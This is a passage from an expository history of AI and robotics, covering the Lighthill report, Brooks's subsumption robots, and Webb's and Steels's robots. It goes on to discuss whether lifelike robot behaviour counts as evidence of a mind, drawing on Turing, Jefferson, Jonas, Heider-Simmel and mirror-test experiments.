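In Britain, robots of this kind became the main target of an official review. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, to assess AI, and it published his report in 1973. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw some value in automation and brain research, but thought the robots had been disappointing and did not connect the two areas. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as problems get bigger.

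Donald Michie, who led the robot work at Edinburgh, defended it. His group's robot, Freddy, used a camera and a mechanical hand to pick parts out of a heap and put together a toy car. McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out AI itself, the study of how to solve problems and achieve goals, which is separate from any application and from the study of brains. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. Minsky's survey shows that they had, but after more than ten years they still had not solved it.

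McCarthy also debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973, though he later gave the date as 1974. In his review he recalled asking why AI researchers should give up after 20 years, when physicists had not mastered turbulence in 100. Lighthill replied that the physicists should give up too. The BBC left this out of the broadcast, and McCarthy wondered whether Lighthill had meant it.

The symbolic researchers had already argued this with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed that early successes in AI had led to stagnation. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that a maturing science looks stagnant to outsiders because its researchers turn to specialised problems. He gave the example of engineers designing supersonic airliners, who could not build a whole aeroplane themselves. This may be right, but it would be little help to a research council,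 because researchers in a field that really was stagnant could say the same.

Papert's better reply was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all possible computers from the "puny machines" of the 1950s. A computer with a million times the capacity might do what the early ones could not. This was a good point, and it applied equally to the small networks that he and Minsky later doubted would work on a larger scale.

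After the report, British funding for AI fell sharply, and robot research at Edinburgh suffered badly. A few universities kept the subject going until the government began to invest heavily in computing again in 1983. Haigh writes that military and government funders in the United States were also losing patience with broken promises by the early 1970s.

### Why cybernetics declined

Cybernetics declined partly because of scientific failures. Ashby's calculations showed how slow a large homeostat would be, and DAMS did not solve the problem. But symbolic AI also ran into the combinatorial explosion, and it survived. Parts of cybernetics also succeeded. Newell, whom Haigh quotes, said that the people who worked on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, where the theory of feedback did very well without being called cybernetics. In a 2018 passage reproduced in *On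 AI vs/as cybernetics*, the statistician Michael Jordan wrote that Wiener's programme, with its emphasis on statistics, pattern recognition and control, had come to dominate the field under McCarthy's name for it, artificial intelligence.

Boden offers two explanations for the neglect of the tortoises. The first is that Walter never published anything at length on their theoretical implications, and other scientists did not respect the books his father drafted for him. This is convincing for Walter but does not explain the wider decline of cybernetics, since Wiener and Ashby both wrote substantial books. The second is that the excited press coverage put scientists off, including some members of the Ratio Club. It probably did, but Boden adds that publicity hurt perceptrons and then symbolic AI in the same way, and symbolic AI recovered.

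Money and institutions explain more, at least in the United States. Symbolic AI had computers, laboratories and doctoral students that kept it going through a bad decade, while cybernetics had relied mostly on dinners and conferences. But money cannot explain why cybernetics initially lost momentum, because the Macy conferences ended in 1953 and the Ratio Club stopped meeting regularly in 1955, several years before ARPA began funding AI.

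## Intelligence without representation: Brooks and the robots of the 1980s and 1990s

In the mid-1980s most mobile robots still worked like Shakey. They planned their moves using a stored model of their surroundings, and most of the computing went into perception and the model. Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist at MIT, proposed doing without the central model. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that the dominant view in AI divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, and that Brooks's alternative "touched off a firestorm of interest".

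### Why start with insects

Brooks's best-known argument is based on the timescale of evolution. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) dates the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that the hard part is moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to stay alive, and that language, expert knowledge and reason are fairly easy to add once a creature can do that.

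Brooks argued that sensing and moving must be harder than reasoning because they took longer to evolve. The dates do not support this very well. About 84 per cent of the 3.5 billion years since life began had passed before the first fish, so for most of that time life consisted of cells and very simple organisms, not anything that sees and walks like a robot. A long wait also need not mean a hard problem, since reasoning may have come late because few animals had much use for it. Brooks considered another objection, that evolution sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He answered that robots based on symbols performed worse than his own. This is better evidence than the dates, though it only covers the tasks he chose.

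His second argument was that "the world is its own best model". A stored model goes out of date when someone moves a chair, while the room itself is always current and contains every detail. A robot that senses the right things often enough can therefore react to the chair without storing a description of it. This works for a chair within range of the sensors, but not for dealing with the next room or predicting what will happen if the robot pushes the chair over. Those cases had led Minsky to say a creature needs a model.

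Brooks also wanted researchers to build complete creatures, however simple, and to test them in ordinary rooms from the start. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he imagined engineers from the 1890s who spend a few hours aboard a modern passenger jet, then go home and copy its seats and windows. He thought AI researchers were doing much the same when they studied separate pieces of human intelligence, such as planning or knowledge representation, and assumed that someone would later join them.

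Brooks could cite Herbert Simon, a researcher in symbolic AI, for the idea that a simple creature can behave in complicated ways. Simon had pointed out that an ant's winding path along a beach reflects the complexity of the beach more than that of the ant. Brooks (1991) complained in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Simon had suggested the same might be true of people, but within two pages had returned to studying how they solve arithmetic puzzles.

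### Avoiding, wandering and exploring

Brooks called his control system the subsumption architecture and described it in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). A 1985 memo of the same title had showed it running only a simulated robot. The real robot, later named Allen, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with a ring of 12 sonar sensors that measured distances by the echoes of sound pulses. Like Shakey, it did most of its computing on a separate machine, linked by radio.

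The program consists of small modules joined by wires, though on Allen the wires existed only in software. Each module is always in one of a few states, 16 at most, and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules share no memory, and no module is in charge of the others. These are the main ones:

| Layer | Module | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: avoid | Feelforce | adds up the repulsion from every object the sonar detects |
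| 0: avoid | Runaway | sends a command to move away if the total is large enough |
| 0: avoid | Collide | sends a halt signal if something is straight ahead |
| 1: wander | Wander | picks a new heading every ten seconds or so |
| 1: wander | Avoid | adds the heading to the total repulsion and sends the resulting command |
| 2: explore | Whenlook | starts a search for open space when the robot has been idle for a few seconds |
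| 2: explore | Pathplan | sends headings towards the place that the search picked out |

Feelforce treats each object as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Suppose one object is 1 metre ahead and another is 2 metres to the left. The first pushes the robot backwards with a force of 1, and the second pushes it to the right with a force of 1/4. With only layer 0 running, Runaway sends the robot backwards, angled about 14 degrees to the right.

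Now suppose Wander picks a heading straight ahead, and that this counts as a forward force of 2. Avoid adds it to the other two:

2 forward − 1 backward = 1 forward, with 1/4 to the right.

Avoid therefore sends the robot forwards and 14 degrees to the right. If it gets within half a metre of the first object, the backward force rises to 4 and the robot turns away.

Runaway and Avoid are now sending different commands to the same motors. Brooks resolved this conflict with a method he called suppression, in which a wire from Avoid joins the wire carrying Runaway's commands. When a message arrives from Avoid, it goes through to the motors as if it had come from Runaway, and anything Runaway sends for a set time afterwards is lost. Runaway keeps sending commands because it receives no signal that they are being blocked. Brooks also used a simpler method called inhibition, in which a message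 on the extra wire blocks a module's output without replacing it.

In the code Brooks published in 1986, one message from Avoid blocks Runaway for 20 units of time, presumably seconds. In later robots the block lasted for only two clock ticks of about 0.04 seconds each, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it failed, the layer below took over again in less than a tenth of a second.

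The robot can still avoid obstacles when Avoid suppresses Runaway, because Avoid uses the repulsion that Feelforce has computed. Collide's halt signal also still works, because it has its own wire. Brooks never altered a lower layer once he had debugged it. Higher layers depend more on lower ones, though, since whoever designs layer 1 has to know what Feelforce produces and where to connect to it.

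Layer 2 works in the same way. Whenlook inhibits Wander so that the robot stays still during the search. Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid and suppresses those from Wander, while another module tracks how far the wheels have turned. If someone steps in front of the robot, the lower layers steer the robot off course and Pathplan corrects the heading from its new position. Brooks had meant layer 2 to find open space with a pair of cameras, but that module was not ready, so he used sonar.

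### How well it worked

Under layer 0, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until someone came near. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With layer 1 it wandered, and with layer 2 it could head for the far side of a room, going round people and squeezing between obstacles.

If the sonar wrongly picked a goal beyond a wall, the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall would nearly cancel out, and the robot would stop. After a few seconds, Whenlook would detect that the robot was idle and start another search, without any module having to work out that a wall was in the way.

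Brooks reported that Allen had not hit anything in several hours of running, but he added that the moving obstacles "have, however, been careful to move slowly". This was a good result for a first robot, though the test was fairly gentle. The paper also lists five higher levels of competence, from making maps to reasoning about how objects behave, none of which Brooks had built. Symbolic researchers were already working on several of these, such as making plans to change the world.

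Brooks acknowledged that Allen and Shakey are hard to compare. Shakey could not have worked in a room full of people walking about, and Allen could not have accepted an instruction to put a particular box in a particular room.

Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry showed how little computing a three-layer control system could need. Each car's system fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and every wire carried a single bit. One layer made the car approach a moving object, and another stopped it when something was too close. Together, these two layers made the car follow people at a short distance, although neither was designed to keep a distance.

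### Herbert and Genghis

Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert, the most ambitious of the early robots. Herbert was supposed to wander through offices, take an empty drink can from a desk and carry the can back to where the robot had started. It had 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser scanner for finding cans, and an arm.

No module could keep information for more than three seconds, and the modules that produced behaviour sent no messages to each other. They coordinated through the robot's effects on the world. When the scanner detected a can, one module turned the robot until the arm was lined up with it. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to reach. When anything broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. If a person put a can into Herbert's hand, the arm would therefore pull back as if the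 robot had found the can itself.

Herbert used the same trick to get home. It followed one set of rules for which way to turn at doors when its fingers were apart and another when they were holding something, and Connell designed the second set so that it would usually take the robot back the way it had come. The can in effect served as a one-bit memory, recording that the robot had finished the first half of its job.

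The parts of this task worked well separately. Brooks reports some tens of trials in which Herbert reliably found cans, more than 100 in which it picked them up, and many hours of reliable navigation, but only one run in which it did everything together. He blamed the hardware, because the chips worked loose from their sockets after 15 minutes or less on average. That explanation is plausible, since loose chips would certainly have made long runs difficult. Still, one complete run can't show how often the parts would have interfered with each other if the chips had stayed in place.

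Genghis was a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram. Brooks lists its layers in the order in which his group added them:

1. Stand up.
2. Walk without using any sensors.
3. Use the forces on the legs to adjust to rough ground.
4. Use the forces to lift a leg over an obstacle that it has hit.
5. Use a tilt sensor to switch off the adjustment to rough ground when it would do harm.
6. Use two whiskers to lift the feet before they hit an obstacle.
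7. Use infrared sensors to detect the warmth of people, and walk only when somebody is there.
8. Change how far the legs swing back on one side, so that the robot turns to follow the person.

No part of Genghis's program tracked the position of the body, or even of a whole leg. Different parts of the network controlled the two motors on each leg. Brooks reported that the robot walked over rough ground and followed people who cooperated, and he credited its robustness to this distributed control. He gave no count of trials or falls and did not compare Genghis with a centrally controlled robot of the same build, so his explanation is plausible but not established.

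Pattie Maes and Brooks also got an early six-legged robot to learn to walk. Modules on each leg recorded what the others were doing, and a switch on the belly closed when the body dropped to the floor. Each module gradually learned when to act and when to stay still, much like the adaptation in parts that Ashby had described. After about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two, the legs settled into the usual insect gait, with three on the ground while the other three swung forward.

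### A map made of behaviours

"Intelligence without representation" overstated the position Brooks was defending by 1991. He said critics were wrong to think he rejected all representation. He rejected a central model and its symbols, but allowed each layer to keep whatever partial information it needed.

Maja Matarić's robot Toto shows how far this concession went. Toto followed office walls using 12 sonars and a compass, and it had a stock of identical, unused modules. Whenever it detected a new landmark, such as a corridor, a free module became the module for that landmark and was linked to the module for the previous one. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button that activated the module for that place. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the length of the route, and the module for Toto's present position used the totals to pick the direction of the shortest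 route.

Suppose the corridor where Toto is standing has two neighbours. A signal from the goal arrives through one with a total of 12 metres and through the other with a total of 20. Toto goes towards the first. When it arrives, the next module makes the same sort of choice, and the robot has no list of the whole route.

Brooks took this as proof that a robot could have goals, plans and expectations without symbols. But Toto's modules stand for places the robot cannot currently sense, and the links between them match the layout of the building, much like the "isomorphism" Ashby had recommended to Craik in 1944. That seems to count as a model of the world. Toto is good evidence that a model need not be central or made of statements in logic. It is also evidence against the slogan, because Matarić added a map when the robot had to reach places beyond the range of its sensors.

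*Intelligence without Robots*, a direct reply to Brooks, raised a different objection to his claim that intelligence needs a body. It argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and that a program can face a real world in an operating system or a database, where experiments are also much cheaper. This is a good answer to part of Brooks's case. He wanted machines to work in places that change while they are acting, and a busy computer network is such a place. He also wanted to prevent researchers from making perception easy for themselves, and experimenters cannot simplify other people's software to suit their programs. But Brooks also argued that symbols have no meaning for a machine unless they are connected to physical experience. The reply's comparison of costs and convenience does not address that claim, and Brooks had not tested it with his robots.

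Brooks chose the title "Elephants Don't Play Chess" to answer people who kept asking what his robots could not do. He thought it unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess. He still believed that his approach would eventually explain human intelligence as well. The philosopher David Kirsh disputed this in 1991, and Brooks went on to test it with a humanoid robot called Cog.

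### What Brooks got from Walter

Brooks knew about Walter's tortoises long before he built Allen. According to Jackson, in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human*, he had built a machine that played noughts and crosses by the age of 12. Two years later he tried to build a robotic tortoise from metal ice-cream tubs and scavenged electrical parts, but he never got it to work. *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* adds that he had read *The Living Brain* as a child, and gives the impression that his copies were more successful. In his book *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks describes a transistor version called Norman that could wander about and respond to light. These accounts are compatible if Norman was a later attempt.

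It is much less clear that the subsumption architecture came from Walter. The 1986 paper does not mention him. Five years later, Brooks wrote that the design was "not originally based on biological models" and that he had arrived at it by repeatedly improving a program to stop a robot bumping into people. In the same paper he praised Walter's robots for seeking goals and learning, and ranked them with the first half-dozen of Braitenberg's vehicles. He thought Walter had been held back because vacuum tubes were too bulky for small robots and because Walter had no way of describing a behaviour as a combination of simpler ones.

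Walter's notes of about 1960 show that Brooks was not quite right about the second of these. Walter wrote that the tortoise's obstacle avoidance was "prepotent" over its two responses to light, meaning that it overrode them, and that this helps the tortoise reach the light by clearing the way. Boden considers this analysis equivalent to the subsumption architecture.

Brooks could hardly have taken the idea from Walter's notes, which were unpublished until Holland printed a long excerpt in 1996, so the close match with them is a rediscovery. But his boyhood enthusiasm is documented, and he might have half-remembered the basic idea for his layers from *The Living Brain*, where Walter says that the machine does not respond to a light until it has dealt with the obstacle.

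It is also too strong to call Walter's and Brooks's designs equivalent. When a tortoise hits a chair leg, its most basic reflex takes over from goal-seeking. In Brooks's robot Allen, the newer, more ambitious layer usually suppresses the older one, although the halt signal still works. The bigger difference is in how the machines were built. Walter's four behaviour patterns all come from the same two tubes, so nobody could have added a fifth without redesigning the circuit. Brooks's modules are separate, so his group could keep adding layers to Genghis without changing the earlier ones. More generally, Walter and Brooks both discovered that one behaviour can interrupt another and still help it succeed, without a central planner to arrange this.

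The robots of the late twentieth century also affected how Walter is remembered. Boden writes that his reputation in cognitive science would be much dimmer today without them. Their success gave people a reason to look in the archive.

### Webb's cricket

Brooks wanted robots that worked, and borrowed from biology when it helped. Barbara Webb, who began her robot experiments at the University of Edinburgh in the early 1990s, wanted to test an explanation of a real animal's behaviour. Female crickets walk towards the song of a male of their own species. Biologists had generally assumed that the female's nervous system recognises the song and then locates its source in a separate step. Webb used a robot to test whether one simple mechanism could do both.

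A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them. Sound therefore reaches each eardrum from the outside and also from the inside, by way of the other ear. The song of one common species has a pitch of about 4,700 cycles a second, so its wavelength is

340 metres per second / 4,700 ≈ 7.2 cm.

Suppose the ears are a quarter of a wavelength apart, or 1.8 cm, and the tube delays sound by another quarter of a cycle. If the male is on the left, sound passing through the tube from left to right reaches the right eardrum at the same time as the sound outside. The two push equally on opposite sides of the eardrum, which stays still. Sound passing from right to left arrives half a cycle late, so it pulls on the left eardrum while the outside sound pushes, and the eardrum moves twice as far. The difference between the two eardrums depends on the pitch, so the ears are already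 partly tuned to the right species.

Webb gave a small wheeled robot two microphones and a circuit that imitated these delays. Each side fed an artificial nerve cell whose activity built up during a sound and leaked away during silence. The cell on the louder side reached its threshold first, and the robot turned a little to that side. The cell could not respond again until its activity had fallen. A cricket's song is a series of short pulses, and the robot could correct its course at each one. If the pulses came too close together, the cells never recovered and the corrections stopped, and if they were too far apart, the robot made too few corrections.

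Webb's robot found its way to a loudspeaker playing cricket song, and did worse when she changed the rate of the pulses. When two loudspeakers played the same song, it generally went to one of them rather than to the space between. It had no part for recognising the song or choosing a mate, though anyone watching might have said it did both. The first version needed a slowed-down song because its processor could not keep up. Webb later built a version with Henrik Lund and John Hallam that approached recordings of real crickets.

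This shows that a single mechanism can do the job, which had been in doubt, but not that crickets use it. In 2004 and 2005 Berthold Hedwig and James Poulet measured how crickets steered while walking on a freely turning ball. The crickets turned towards individual pulses within about 60 milliseconds, too quickly to have recognised a pattern first, much as one would expect from Webb's robot. But once an attractive song had been playing for a while, they also turned towards sounds with the wrong pattern, which they would otherwise have ignored. So Webb was right about the simple steering, but there also seems to be a separate, slower process that recognises the song, as the older view held, and switches the steering on.

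### Steels's charging station

Luc Steels's group at the Free University of Brussels worked with the Oxford zoologist David McFarland, using robots to study how an animal divides its time. An animal must feed enough to avoid starving but still leave time for everything else. Steels built an arena in which small robots faced the same problem. It contained a charging station with a bright lamp above it, and several boxes containing lamps that drew on the same limited supply of electricity. When a robot pushed repeatedly against a box, the lamp inside dimmed for a while, leaving more power for the station.

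If the supply is 100 watts and each of four boxes takes 20, the station gets the remaining 20 watts. A robot that puts out two of the lamps raises this to 60 watts, but it uses up its own battery doing so. It cannot push boxes while charging, but a second robot can. Each robot therefore does better if the other works while it charges, even though neither has instructions to cooperate.

The robots had separate behaviours for approaching a light, avoiding obstacles and so on, all running at once. They could find the station, recharge and go back to the boxes. This was a real advance on Walter's tortoises and their hutch in Bristol, because nobody recorded a tortoise completing that cycle. The experiment is much weaker as a test of ideas about cooperation in animals, because Steels designed the arena so that one robot's work would benefit another. The same arrangement also rewards a robot that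 never touches the boxes and charges whenever another robot has put out the lamps.

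## Whether lifelike behaviour is evidence of a mind

Anyone who watched Steels's robots leave their boxes to recharge could easily have called them hungry. The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had warned against such descriptions in *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons that he gave six months before Walter showed his tortoises to the press.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes Jefferson on Walter's idea. Jefferson said that a toy tortoise could move as if it disliked bright light and damp and was frightened of noise, and that a good demonstrator might get credulous people to call it a real tortoise. But he thought another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

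Jefferson's most famous passage makes a claim that no amount of watching could settle. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. A machine might signal grief when its valves fused, which he called "an easy contrivance", but he denied that any mechanism could feel the grief.

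Outward signs of feeling can be easy to contrive. Walter could have fitted a tortoise with a buzzer that sounded whenever the battery ran low, but nobody who had seen him install it would have thought the tortoise was now in distress.

### Turing's reply

Turing read the lecture, probably around Christmas 1949, and marked his copy in pencil. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with two hidden players, a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator is often wrong.

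Turing replied to Jefferson that if only the feelings themselves count, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that the same is true of other people, and that instead of arguing about it forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing also imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call this "an easy contrivance" if the machine could keep it up.

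Turing's oral examination is a strong answer to Jefferson, because an examiner can ask about anything, while a buzzer can give only one signal. Turing's appeal to the polite convention that everyone thinks is less convincing, because people have better grounds than politeness for believing that others have minds. Other people have similar brains and histories as well as similar behaviour, whereas a machine that plays the imitation game well shares only the behaviour.

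McCarthy and Shannon raised a different difficulty in *Automata Studies*. They liked the fact that Turing's criterion avoided "metaphysical notions of consciousness", but they noticed that a machine could satisfy it by looking up every reply in a suitable dictionary. Such a dictionary would have to be absurdly large. If the interrogator types only 100 words, and each can be any of 1,000, the number of possible inputs is

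1,000^100 = 10^300,

and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The example therefore shows that good conversation doesn't logically require thought, but it gives no reason to suspect that any real machine works this way.

Turing may not have meant the game as a practical test. Gonçalves points out that Turing kept changing the players, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) also reads the game as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do. Gonçalves adds that the human player, whom Turing left out of his other tests, may come from Jefferson's image of a real tortoise beside the artificial one. The timing fits, but that is only circumstantial evidence. Turing did not claim that a successful machine would have feelings. He accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but thought people could decide whether machines think without solving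 it.

### Needs of its own

In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas accused Wiener's group of confusing having a purpose with serving one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fired it. Jonas argued that sensing and moving, even when connected by feedback, are not enough to give a machine a purpose of its own. An animal chases its prey because it is hungry, and it is hungry because a living body has to keep replacing its own material or die. A machine has no such need, since it can stand idle indefinitely and still be the same machine.

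The tortoises come closest to answering him, because Walter meant them to seek their hutch when their batteries ran down. But a flat battery only stops a tortoise, and Walter's own ran again after standing unused for decades. Ashby's homeostat also falls short as an answer. It changes its settings whenever one of its essential variables, the position of a magnet, goes beyond a limit, but Ashby chose that limit, and the homeostat comes to no harm if the magnet stays beyond it.

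Jonas's line between animals and machines is a little less clear than he thought. Tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops and revive years later when they get wet, but it would be odd to conclude that they had never needed anything. His argument also allows for a machine with needs, such as a robot that had to keep repairing itself from materials it found. Even if needs are necessary for a mind, they may not be sufficient, because bacteria also have a metabolism and few people think they feel hungry.

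### What people know about animals

The cyberneticians replied to such critics that people judge animals by their behaviour, so refusing to judge machines the same way is inconsistent. Walter relied on the same argument when he remarked that the tortoise's mirror dance might pass for self-awareness in an animal.

But people also have evidence from anatomy and ancestry. A dog has nerves like those that carry pain signals in humans, and its brain shares an ancestry with the human brain. Experimenters can combine such evidence with behaviour. In 2000, researchers at the University of Bristol gave chickens a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame chickens ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate. This suggests they were in pain, because the drug relieves pain in people. Nobody could run an equivalent test on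 one of Walter's tortoises, which had no part that a painkiller would affect.

The philosopher John Danaher has defended a modern version of the cyberneticians' position, called ethical behaviourism, which holds that a robot's observable behaviour is enough to settle its moral status. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* objects that psychologists gave up strict behaviourism because they could not explain behaviour without inner processes. Psychologists still infer most of those processes from behaviour, which limits the comparison. But they also examine the brain directly when they can, and it is hard to see why anyone assessing a robot should ignore its inner workings.

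### Triangles in a house

Behaviour is also weaker evidence if observers see minds in almost anything that moves. Heider and Simmel (1944) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* with a silent film of about two and a half minutes. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures, so that the shapes seemed to go in and out of a rectangle with a flap for a door.

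They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Nineteen told a connected story, and all but one of the 34 described the shapes as living things, mostly people. The exception wrote of a solid triangle entering a rectangle, but by the end even she was calling the triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel then told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. The answers were remarkably similar:

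| Question | Most common kind of answer | Women who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of person is the large triangle? | aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully | 35 |
| What kind of person is the disc? | frightened, timid, dependent | 27 |
| Why did the triangles fight? | two men were fighting over a woman | 18 |
| Why did the disc go into the house? | to hide or to get away from the fight | 33 |
| Why did the large triangle break the house? | it was angry that the others had escaped | 34 |

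These figures measure how much viewers agreed, not how readily they saw minds, because the instructions had told them to see the shapes as people. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still interpreted the movements as human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one story, the large triangle was Man, beset by Woman, Evil and Fate.

Heider and Simmel had made the shapes act out a fight and a chase, so their film was hardly neutral. Later experimenters have used films without a plot for comparison. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* describes 12 animations in which two triangles drift at random, move together towards something, or behave as if one were trying to influence the other. People mention intentions more often for some kinds of movement than for others, so they do not attribute minds to everything that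 moves.

Someone who writes that the triangle chased the disc may also be using such language just to save words. Heider and Simmel used some of it in their own summary of the film, because a geometrical description "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand".

### Hammers and off switches

What people do is therefore better evidence of what they believe than the words they choose. In 2005, three small vehicles in Braitenberg's style were shown at a museum in Antwerp. They steered away from silence and towards sound, and drew on the floor with marker pens. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) reports that when a vehicle approached visitors' feet, some visitors told it off or knelt to pet it. This is only an anecdote, and people in a museum may well have been playing along.

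Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007), in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, ran a controlled experiment with a similar machine. Their toy robot had two light sensors, headed for a torch and stopped in the dark, much like Braitenberg's aggressive vehicle, 2b. Fourteen students got a robot with both sensors at full sensitivity, while 11 others got one with a sensor turned down to its minimum, so that it wandered about instead of following the light. Each student played with a robot for three minutes. A laptop then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot.

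Students hit the light-following robot 3.4 times on average and the wandering one 9.6 times. Some protested, and one said the robot was innocent. Bartneck and colleagues took hesitation to destroy a robot as a sign that people see it as alive, but the number of hits is a poor measure of hesitation. The students had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving, so someone who hit harder needed fewer blows. The damage did not differ significantly between the two groups. The experimenters had planned to time the hesitation, but the camera recorded no sound. People may also be reluctant to smash a gadget that works, whether or not they think it is alive.

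Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) describe in *Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer do* an experiment in which people took three times as long to switch off an agreeable, intelligent robot as a disagreeable, unintelligent one.

A robot's behaviour can lead people to attribute some mental states to it more readily than others. In *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023), some participants saw a small humanoid robot called NAO malfunction, show fear and ask for help. They rated it more capable of emotion than a comparison group did, but no more capable of desires or intentions. People also attribute emotions to robots that don't look human. In *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations*, people petted and praised a robot that imitated a dog's behaviour, and judged from how it greeted them whether it had done something wrong.

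People don't always trust these reactions. In *Are They Really Trying to Save Their Buddy?*, viewers watched a video of a four-legged robot. Only 45.9 per cent of those who felt an emotion were sure about it, compared with 84.8 per cent of those who felt nothing. Many of those who felt an emotion apparently felt sorry for the robot but wondered whether they should.

Together, the experiments show that people respond to certain movements as signs of a mind even when they know they are looking at cardboard or a toy. An audience's reaction to a tortoise is therefore almost worthless as evidence about the tortoise. The same reaction is usually right in everyday life, because such movements usually come from people and animals, which do have minds.

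### Self-recognition

Self-recognition ought to be a better test than an audience's impression, because an experimenter can define it and check for it. In 1950 Walter claimed that the tortoise recognised itself, because it danced in front of a mirror. The dance arose because the reflection of its headlamp made the headlamp go out. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* quotes him as writing that this made the tortoise superior to many "high" animals, which treat their reflection as another animal. He also suggested that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the surroundings. This is a sensible hypothesis about animals, whether or not the tortoise is an example.

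In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced a much stricter test. He gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened or greeted the reflection, but after about three days they began to use the mirror to pick food from their teeth and look at parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put a red dye, which they could not smell or feel, on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back, and then they touched them repeatedly. Marked chimpanzees that had never used a mirror did not do this, and neither did monkeys.

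A mark on a tortoise's shell would make no difference to its circuit, so it would fail Gallup's test, but that could be because nobody had built it to pass. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner showed how far training could take three pigeons. They first rewarded the pigeons for pecking blue spots on their own bodies. Separately, they trained them to find spots on the wall that were visible only in a mirror, by turning round and pecking the real place. They then put a spot on each pigeon's breast, under a bib that hid it from direct view. The pigeons had never learned to use a mirror to find spots on their bodies, but they pecked towards the spot when the mirror was uncovered and mostly did not when it was covered.

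Epstein and his colleagues concluded that a history of rewards could explain such behaviour without any concept of self. Other researchers failed to repeat the result in 1994, but two Japanese psychologists succeeded in 2014 after long training. The pigeon results show that passing the test does not prove self-awareness. But Braitenberg's law suggests that two animals can behave alike for different reasons, and this may be true of pigeons and chimpanzees, since nobody had rewarded Gallup's chimpanzees for touching marks or looking at their teeth.

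In 2019 a team led by Masanori Kohda reported that three of four cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, scraped their throats after seeing a coloured mark there in a mirror. Either some fish recognise themselves or the test is easier than Gallup thought. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because an animal that relies on smell may take no interest in mirrors. The chimpanzees' most convincing behaviour was arguably their use of the mirror for their own purposes before the test.

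### When the mechanism is known

A little probability shows why opening up the tortoise changes the verdict. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that a creature recognises itself. They expect it to dance at a mirror with a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it does not. After seeing the dance, they should put the probability of self-recognition at

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

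They then find a circuit that produces the dance in front of anything that reflects enough light. They should now expect the dance whether or not the creature recognises itself, so both 0.9 and 0.1 become 1, and the probability that it recognises itself returns to 0.5. Finding the circuit means the dance is no longer evidence for self-recognition, but it isn't evidence against it either.

The tortoise's complete circuit diagram shows that nothing in it stores information about the tortoise, and even a white surface can set off the dance it does in front of a mirror. The tortoise therefore does not recognise itself, even in a modest sense that leaves feelings aside.

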